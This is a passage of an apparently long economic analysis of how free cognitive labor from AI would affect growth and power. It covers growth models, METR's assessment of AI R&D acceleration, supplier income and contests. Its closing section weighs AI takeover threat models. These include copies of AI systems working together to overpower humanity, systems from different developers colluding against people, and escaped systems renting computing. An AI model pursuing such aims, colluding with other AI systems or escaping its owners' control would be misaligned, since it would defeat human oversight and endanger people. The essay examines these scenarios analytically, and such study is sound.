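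The two simulations differ so much because each turn of the flywheel adds more output in one than in the other. Suppose output rises by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, so the extra research eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. In the private business simulation, those ideas eventually raise output by 0.95 percent, including the effects of automation and of the extra equipment that firms build. The next turn raises output by 0.90 percent, the one after that by 0.86 percent, and so on. In the computer simulation, the first turn raises output by 2.06 percent, and every later turn raises it by more than the one before.

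If each turn of the loop returns more than it started with, growth explodes. If it returns less, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, which can still be very high. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, growth in the private business simulation heads toward 19 percent a year, but extremely slowly. By the same reasoning, each 1 percent returns only about 0.35 percent in the model of Korinek and colleagues, because ideas in that model raise long-run output about one for one and do not automate anything.

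### The dispute over how fast automation will spread

The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation. It predicts that robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. People would then no longer be the weak links, and shortages of things like energy would limit growth instead. Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for doubt, because they have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency. Because the forecast relies on robots, it also goes well beyond free cognitive labor, which leaves physical work to people.

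Coey's criticism applies even without robots. Jones and Tonetti put all ideas into a single stock, so their model cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. Coey also suggests that AI could change the idea equation. If scientists could find and combine earlier work more easily, φ would be higher and discoveries would not get harder so quickly. If they chose their projects better, λ would be higher. Firms could also add digital workers much as they add equipment, which would ease the shortage of human labor. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than modeling them.

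*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with separate research sectors. Discoveries in one sector can speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite. No real economy could reach that point, so the result means that growth would keep speeding up until it hit some limit the model leaves out.

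Aghion, Jones and Jones reached a related conclusion in 2019. As Jones and Tonetti summarize, growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, but tasks that people still do may hold it back. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a wider group of models in which machines can do essentially all work, including building more machines.

Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, points out that many past inventions automated part of research by providing better scientific tools and equipment. None visibly changed the US economy's long-run growth rate, and it may have taken all of them just to keep growth at 2 percent. This is good evidence that partial automation of research does not lead to explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about automating nearly all of research, which nobody has done.

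The slow forecasts differ from the explosive ones mainly in how quickly machines take over the tasks that hold back research and production. Both kinds of forecast allow for weak links and for ideas getting harder to find. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, and growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines do the last tasks. Korinek co-wrote both the paper in which research adds 0.6 percent to ideas by 2030 and the one with a singularity within six years.

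### Where thinking is the bottleneck, and where experiments are

Free cognitive labor would automate the thinking in research, but people would still have to run the experiments with the same laboratories and instruments. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of its tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the field's bottlenecks are. His examples range from cancer treatments to software design.

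We can combine this with the idea equation to see how much thinking's share of research costs matters. Suppose thinking becomes free, σ between thinking and everything else in research is 0.5, and spending on the other inputs stays on its old path. If thinking used to account for 60 percent of research costs, research input rises to 2.5 times its old level under the limit formula. The table also assumes that λ is 1, that ideas would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year, and that they get harder to find at the rate Korinek and colleagues use.

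| Part of research costs that paid for thinking | Research input | Extra ideas after 10 years | After 30 years | In the long run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 12% | 24% | 38% |
| 90% | 10 | 51% | 89% | 124% |

If thinking makes up 30 percent of the cost of research, making it free has a modest effect even after decades. If it makes up 90 percent, making it free raises the stock of ideas by half within ten years. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a given percentage increase in ideas eventually raises output by about the same percentage, on top of the one-time gain from free thinking. The table leaves out the flywheel, so the gains could be larger. It also treats all research as one field, though in practice some fields would speed up much more than others.

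Mathematics is close to the extreme case where research requires only thinking, because a proof needs no laboratory. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, another AI model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, which means almost no work remained once someone had thought of it.

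To test a drug, researchers have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see what happens, and a trial that measures survival over five years takes at least five years. Free cognitive labor could still help by identifying drugs likely to fail before anyone tests them, so that each trial produces more useful results. But it could not replace the trial, because the outcome depends on facts about the human body that nobody knows yet.

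The fields that free cognitive labor would speed up most may not be the ones that would raise GDP most. A proof may have no practical use for decades, if ever. A better battery could raise output within a few years, but engineers first have to build and test many versions.

### What AI developers found in 2026

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for patients or crops, but they do need a great many chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or of training data, could slow this down. Better chips have long helped engineers design the next generation of chips, so a feedback loop does not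 have to be explosive.

The most detailed evidence so far comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on the performance of Anthropic's models, the computing power used to train them, and staffing, reviewed staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the assessment.

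METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

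These figures are uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve most easily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. That would require the acceleration to continue through stages of research that lack evidence so far.

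By contrast, Google DeepMind, another leading developer, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This result would follow from the weak-links argument if writing code had not been the main constraint on the research. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The October finding may have described an early stage, or the two statements may be based on different measures of progress.

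Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled, research in general has not, because AI development is a small part of it. The direct product of AI development is better AI, which raises output only when people use it. In Korinek and colleagues' framework, faster AI development would first make the number of tasks AI can do, and the savings on each one, grow more quickly. That would make their extreme GDP scenario more likely by 2030, long before a larger stock of ideas in medicine, energy or materials had much effect on output.

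## How far output gains limit the power that cheap thinking buys

Someone who controls cheap thinking can sell it and spend the money, or use it directly to persuade, deceive or harm other people. Estimates of output mainly help limit how much money they could make, because nobody can earn more from an economy than it produces. But a supplier's income depends far more on how many competitors it has than on how much output rises.

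### What a supplier of thinking can earn

If several suppliers can produce unlimited thinking at no cost, competition pushes its price to zero, so they earn nothing from it whether economic output rises by 1 percent or sevenfold.

Customers will not pay a sole supplier of thinking more than a person would charge for the same work. At today's wages, the supplier could therefore earn at most what people in cognitive occupations earn now, about $12 trillion a year.

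This ceiling on the price falls as people lose their jobs. Those who move into physical work push down pay there, and they would return to their old jobs for anything better. The supplier therefore can't charge more for an hour of thinking than an hour of physical work pays. Suppose σ is 0.5, nobody adds capital, and all workers start out earning the same. The supplier then earns the most on just replacing the last human thinker. At that point the economy has 2.66 times its original amount of physical labor and, for the two to cost the same, 2.66 times its original amount of thinking:

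1 / Y = 0.374 / 2.66 + 0.226 / 2.66 + 0.40 = 0.626

Output is 1.60 times its original level. The price of thinking in this formula is proportional to (Y / T)², which has fallen to 0.36, so an hour that used to cost $60 costs about $22. The supplier's income, as a fraction of original GDP, is

0.374 × 2.66 × 0.36 = 0.36

or $11.6 trillion a year. If thinking were free, output would reach 2.06 times its original level, so the supplier's pricing costs the economy about $15 trillion a year. A second supplier with the same technology could reduce the $11.6 trillion to almost nothing, and output would rise.

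If thinking becomes very cheap, its suppliers earn much less from it than people do today. Suppose competition makes thinking 99 percent cheaper relative to other inputs, with σ still at 0.5. Firms then use ten times as much thinking (the square root of 100) with each unit of other inputs, and their spending on it falls from $37.40 to $3.74 for every $62.60 they spend on other inputs. Thinking's share of GDP falls from 37 percent to about 6 percent. Output rises by 51 percent if the other inputs stay the same, but suppliers collect only about $2.7 trillion, and they spend much of that on chips and electricity.

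This result depends on σ being below 1. If σ were 2, the same price cut would raise thinking's share of GDP to 98 percent. Suppliers' potential earnings therefore have no such limit in estimates where thinking is a good substitute for everything else, such as Epoch AI's tenfold increase.

Jones questions the common prediction that all income will eventually go to AI and none to workers, and offers computers as a possible precedent. Almost every business needs computers, yet their share of US GDP has fallen to about 2 percent, or about $640 billion a year. But many firms make and own computers, so we can't infer much from this example about what a sole supplier could earn.

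### Small for an economy, large for one actor

A 1 percent gain in US output is worth about $322 billion a year. Spread over roughly 340 million Americans, it comes to about $950 each, less than they gain from a typical year of economic growth. If one actor received all of it, that actor could nearly match China's military spending.

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 percent of world GDP. The United States accounted for a third of the total. The table compares these budgets with the gains and incomes calculated for the US economy.

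| Amount | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---:|
| Russia's military spending | 190 |
| Acemoglu's gain in TFP after ten years | 210 |
| 1 percent of US GDP | 322 |
| China's military spending | 336 |
| Income from computers, at 2 percent of US GDP | 640 |
| US military spending | 954 |
| Spending on thinking after a 99 percent price cut | 2,700 |
| World military spending | 2,887 |
| Most that a sole supplier of thinking could earn, at σ = 0.5 | 11,600 |
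| What people in US cognitive occupations earn today | 12,000 |

Even Acemoglu's estimate of the output gain, the lowest of the well-known ones, exceeds Russia's military budget. If σ = 0.5, a sole supplier could pay for all the world's armed forces four times over. A low estimate of the output gain therefore limits one actor's income only if many people share the gain.

Money doesn't turn into military strength quickly. China has raised its military spending for 31 years in a row and doesn't plan to finish modernizing its forces until 2035, according to SIPRI. Military budgets are also hard to compare across countries, because SIPRI converts them at market exchange rates and a dollar usually hires more soldiers in a poorer country. If a company collected more than a fifth of GDP, a government would probably tax it, regulate it or take it over long before the company could buy an army.

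A few companies already direct sums of this size. Morgan Stanley forecasts that the five largest AI data center companies will make more than $800 billion of capital investments in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to a Greg Ip column quoted by the blog The Dangerous Economist (2026). The 2027 figure would be 3.3 percent of GDP and more than the projected US defense budget. Yet Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI had raised annual US output by just under $100 billion in mid-2026. Companies can thus control far more resources than AI has added to output, because investors pay for gains they expect later. These companies are buying chips and buildings, which give them influence over who can use AI but no direct means of force.

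The owners of capital as a group stand to gain much more. In all of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, income shifts from workers to investors, which could start a political fight over who benefits, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. In the extreme scenario, capital's share of GDP rises from 40 to 55 percent and the economy is 32 percent larger, so owners receive about $11 trillion a year more than they would have without AI. How much power this gives any one owner depends on how many there are and whether they want the same things.

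### Why factories, fuel and rivals still matter

There is a good case that limits on output gains also limit power. An actor with unlimited thinking and nothing else can design a drone but can't build, fuel or repair one. Weapons, like staircases, take metal, machine tools and workers to make, so the limit formula should apply to both. If an arms manufacturer's costs were divided like the whole economy's, ten times as much thinking would raise its production by 51 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 12 percent at σ = 0.2.

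The strength of this argument depends on the estimated gain in output. It is strongest in the first few years, when the stock of equipment has hardly changed. It is much weaker if free cognitive labor eventually increases output sevenfold, because an economy that can build seven times as many machines can also build more weapons. If robots could do physical work as well, the shortage of workers would no longer limit production.

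The argument also applies only to force that an actor has to build. Someone who gains control of existing equipment doesn't need a factory, at least until the equipment wears out.

The second part of the case is that rivals can use the same AI. Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people should compare an advanced AI system with humans who have the latest tools, not with unaided humans. An AI system that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022. Similarly, if every government and company gets better analysts at once, none necessarily gains on the others.

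Grace also doubts that intelligence gives individuals much power. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge other people discovered and from institutions that let millions work together. If Bob were twice as intelligent, he would earn somewhat more and buy a larger share of the same technology everyone else uses, but he would not get technology twice as good.

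As evidence, AI Impacts cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. That advantage is modest, but the estimates compare people who each have one brain and about 16 waking hours a day, so we can infer little from them about someone who can run a million copies of a capable mind. Grace's point about shared technology is stronger, since even a million copies have to buy chips, power and materials from the rest of the economy.

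The claim that rivals can buy the same thinking depends on whether sellers offer it to everyone at about the same time. If one developer keeps its best system for internal use, rivals have to use older ones. Faster research could then widen the lead, because the developer would also get better weapons, software or AI systems first. The size of the GDP gain doesn't show whether this will happen. High estimates of output usually assume that cheap thinking spreads widely, so a very large gain could leave many rivals well equipped. A developer that keeps its best system to itself might gain an advantage without raising GDP much.

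### GDP as a measure of power

Scholars of great power politics have traditionally used GDP as the best single proxy for a state's power, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, which discusses a book by the political scientist Michael Beckley. They reason that a state with a larger economy can extract more wealth to support its aims abroad. If this were right, a 12 percent gain in output would give a state roughly 12 percent more power.

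Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that GDP and military spending exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries such as China and India, because they count a country's wealth and weapons without deducting what it pays to police, protect and serve its own people. Beckley proposes measuring what is left after those costs. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* also describes GDP, along with a widely used index of national capabilities, as unsatisfactory on its own.

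Measuring power in net terms can make a small gain in output look much more important. Suppose a country produces 100 and spends 80 on feeding, policing and looking after its people, which leaves 20 for other purposes. If output rises by 12 percent and that spending stays the same, the amount left rises from 20 to 32, a gain of 60 percent. If output rises by 60 percent, the amount left rises to 80.

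Higher costs could also cancel the gain. If cheap hacking and fraud forced the same country to spend another 12 on protection, it would have no more left over than before, despite producing more. Governments would probably also have to support people who had lost cognitive jobs. Beckley's argument therefore weakens any estimate, high or low, that simply scales power with GDP.

Private actors don't have the same costs as a state. A company with a large data center has to pay for chips, electricity and security, but not for schools or pensions. It could therefore have more money to spend freely than a country with a much larger total income.

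### Contests, theft and persuasion

Output gains level off because extra thinking adds less and less to production. After a certain point, for example, more thought barely improves the design of a staircase. In a contest, the result depends on how well each side does relative to its opponent, so more thinking can remain useful much longer. Grace makes this point about competitive tasks, but adds that if all sides invest equally, none ends up better off.

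Economists often assume that each side's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the total strength, so two equal sides each have a 50 percent chance. If strength depends only on thinking, as it nearly does in a complicated lawsuit, a side that gets ten times as much thinking as its opponent has a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or 91 percent. If strength instead depends on thinking and physical inputs in the same way as output does, with σ at 0.5, ten times as much thinking multiplies a side's strength by only 1.51. Its chance of winning is then 1.51 out of 2.51, or 60 percent, and even unlimited thinking raises it only to 62 percent.

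Output estimates are thus a reasonable guide to contests that need a lot of equipment and people, but a poor one to those fought mostly in courts, markets, computer networks or public debate. In both cases, the advantage disappears if the other side gets the same amount of thinking. The model may also understate how much small advantages matter. If the chances of winning depended on the square of each side's strength, the 60 percent chance would become about 70 percent.

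GDP also leaves out most of what people gain by taking from others. Someone who steals or extorts $1 billion becomes $1 billion richer without adding to output. Persuasion can be worth even more, because anyone who could influence how the US government uses its $954 billion military budget would gain a great deal of power without earning any of that money.

Cheap thinking would also help people resist manipulation. Grace describes a possible future in which much better advertisements soon provoke much better defenses, and very capable virtual prosecutors face equally capable virtual defense attorneys, though she guesses that AI has a lot of room to outperform people. Such a balance is plausible where both sides know they are in a contest and can pay for help. It offers less reassurance to people who don't know that the messages they receive are part of a campaign. Estimates of output can't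 be used to determine whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, because GDP doesn't measure either side's success.

### Damage to a single weak link

The weak links that keep gains small also make sabotage more damaging, so Jones thinks they may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's model, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, so losing one task can stop everything that depends on it.

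The table shows the effect of changing only the amount of a single task that costs 1 percent of GDP. It applies the asymmetry Baqaee and Farhi found for complements to a much smaller part of the economy than all cognitive labor.

| Amount of the task | Output at σ = 0.2 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unlimited | +0.3% | +1% |
| Half as much | −3% | −1% |
| One-tenth as much | −68% | −8% |
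| None | −100% | −100% |

At σ = 0.5, losing nine-tenths of the task costs about $2.7 trillion a year, roughly eight times what the economy would gain from an unlimited amount of it. At σ = 0.2, the loss is more than 200 times the gain. A low σ implies that free thinking would add little to output, but also that damage to an essential service would be very expensive, so the lowest output estimates are the least reassuring about this kind of harm.

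These losses assume that the task stays scarce for a whole year and that nobody finds a workaround. A payments network that fails for a day causes a much smaller loss, since shops can take cash and customers can wait. Backup systems, spare parts and repair crews reduce the damage, and free cognitive labor could help engineers find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. But physical repairs still take time, even when the fault is known.

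Some harms don't work through production. Jones estimates that people in the United States in effect gave up 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Using the common assumption that avoiding one death is worth $10 million, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Acemoglu's gain in TFP comes to about $600 per American a year, so it would take more than 160 years to reach $100,000, while a gain of 60 percent of GDP would take less than two years.

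Jones also suggests that nuclear weapons have been manageable because very few actors have them. Cheap expertise could put other dangerous abilities within reach of many more people, whatever happened to total output, though many of them would still lack the necessary materials, equipment or practical skill.

Controlling people takes more than the ability to harm them. An actor has to make a believable threat and withstand the response, which usually requires resources that others can't easily seize. Someone who only wants to destroy something needs much less. The weak-link argument is therefore strong evidence that cheap thinking could be dangerous, but weaker evidence that it could bring lasting power.

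### Spending that raises GDP and lowers welfare

Acemoglu tries to quantify "bad tasks," new activities such as online manipulation that raise GDP but make people worse off. He combines results from an experiment on social media with the revenue of companies that sell digital advertising.

Bursztyn and co-authors (2023) asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to stop using TikTok or Instagram for a month, and the answers averaged $53 across the two platforms. But users would also have paid an average of $19 to get everyone they knew, including themselves, off the platforms, which suggests that many used them mainly because their friends did. Acemoglu assumes that a platform could collect the full $53 from each user, so every $53 of revenue comes with a net loss of $19, or 36 cents per dollar.

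He then adds up $460 billion of revenue at five technology companies, or 1.64 percent of US GDP, and $78 billion spent on computer security, or 0.28 percent. Assuming that attackers spend at least a third as much as defenders brings the total to 2 percent of GDP. If new activities of this kind were as large, GDP would rise by 2 percent while welfare changed by

0.02 × −0.36 = −0.0072

or a loss equal to 0.72 percent of GDP. The journal version prints 0.072 percent, which is a misplaced decimal point. At the 2026 level of income, GDP would rise by about $640 billion a year and people would be worse off by the equivalent of about $230 billion.

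The size of this estimate means very little. Acemoglu calls it "extremely preliminary" and "merely suggestive," and acknowledges that much digital advertising, especially on Google's search engine, isn't manipulative. The revenue of Google's parent company and Meta also includes sales outside the United States, so it shouldn't all count as a share of US GDP. But including people who don't use the platforms would raise the loss per dollar from 36 cents to about 57 cents.

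The blog post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu gives no evidence that harms from AI would resemble those from social media, or that bad new tasks would outweigh good ones. That is a fair criticism of the example as a forecast, but it doesn't affect his estimate of 0.66 percent, because he leaves new tasks out of that calculation.

The accounting point holds despite the criticism. If a company pays for AI that manipulates customers, and the customers pay for AI that protects them, both payments can add to GDP even if neither side ends up better off. So part of any measured gain could come from people using AI against each other. This affects high estimates more than low ones, because high estimates include large amounts of additional thinking, while low ones count only savings on existing work.

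### A large population of AI systems

The link between output and power changes if the actor using cheap thinking is a population of AI systems pursuing aims of its own, rather than a person, company or government, because an AI system doesn't normally receive the income from its work. Grace argues that companies would usually sell what AI systems produce and that the proceeds would go to the systems' human owners. AI systems could also lack legal rights, allies and a reputation for honesty, all of which help people gain power. Employers might prefer a less capable combination of people and simple tools if they couldn't predict what an AI system would do.

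On this view, even a huge gain in output wouldn't necessarily give AI systems any power of their own. This conclusion depends on owners staying in control, which is the point in dispute. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could show that it is overwhelmingly likely.

Holden Karnofsky made the opposing argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* in 2022. He argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people could overpower humanity if enough of them worked together. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running a copy of it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number equals 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and is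 more than 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces.

The weak-links calculation casts doubt on Karnofsky's further suggestion that such a population could earn enough to expand and create a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. If 300 million copies each did as much work as one of the roughly 100 million people in US cognitive occupations, and sold it all in the United States, the supply of thinking would quadruple. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by 39 percent and the copies would earn about $4.4 trillion a year, far less than the existing $32 trillion economy. If their number grew to three billion, their total income would fall to less than $1 trillion, because the price of thinking would drop faster than the quantity rose.

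But the argument from numbers doesn't depend on a virtual economy of that size. Even if only 1 percent of the copies worked on gaining power, they would outnumber the US armed forces. But they would be doing cognitive work, so they would need people or machines to take physical action for them. Karnofsky replies that AI systems could recruit human allies and operate existing equipment remotely. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who could reach us only through the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about such a population.

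Karnofsky responds that competing companies and governments offer little protection if their AI systems cooperate against people. In that case, the total number of AI systems matters more than how many organizations own them. This is an exception to the argument that rivals can buy the same thinking, but it requires systems built by different developers to share an aim and rely on each other. If some systems reliably helped people detect the ones working against them, having more systems could make people safer.

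Grace accepts that a large enough quantity of AI thinking could be decisive. AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than one great mathematician probably couldn't take over the world, she writes, but systems as capable as a million modern civilizations probably could. The outcome also depends on how much of their thinking serves their own aims rather than the tasks people assign, which she treats as an open empirical question. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that even if somewhat superhuman systems did best by working within existing institutions, later systems would be capable enough to take over. However, the ability needed to take over could keep rising, because people would have better AI tools to defend themselves.

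The post *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* tentatively concludes that a scenario in which hundreds of millions of AI researchers turn on their employer leaves out geopolitics and the general messiness of events. Governments would probably notice and react to a company with a workforce that large, although they might also compete to build similar workforces of their own.

Amodei's later estimate, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that the computers used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Five million copies at 60 times human speed would do as much work as Karnofsky's several hundred million, so the two estimates are compatible. Speed would also help in a contest, because the copies could respond before people had finished discussing what to do.

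The cost of running AI systems limits all these numbers. At $2 per hour of human-equivalent work, 300 million AI workers each working 2,000 hours a year would cost $1.2 trillion, slightly more than the investment Morgan Stanley forecasts for the five largest companies in 2027. A group of AI systems that had escaped its owners' control and had $1 billion a year to spend could rent enough computing for only about 250,000 workers. To approach the populations Karnofsky describes, it would need much cheaper computing, more income, or access to computers that someone else was paying for.
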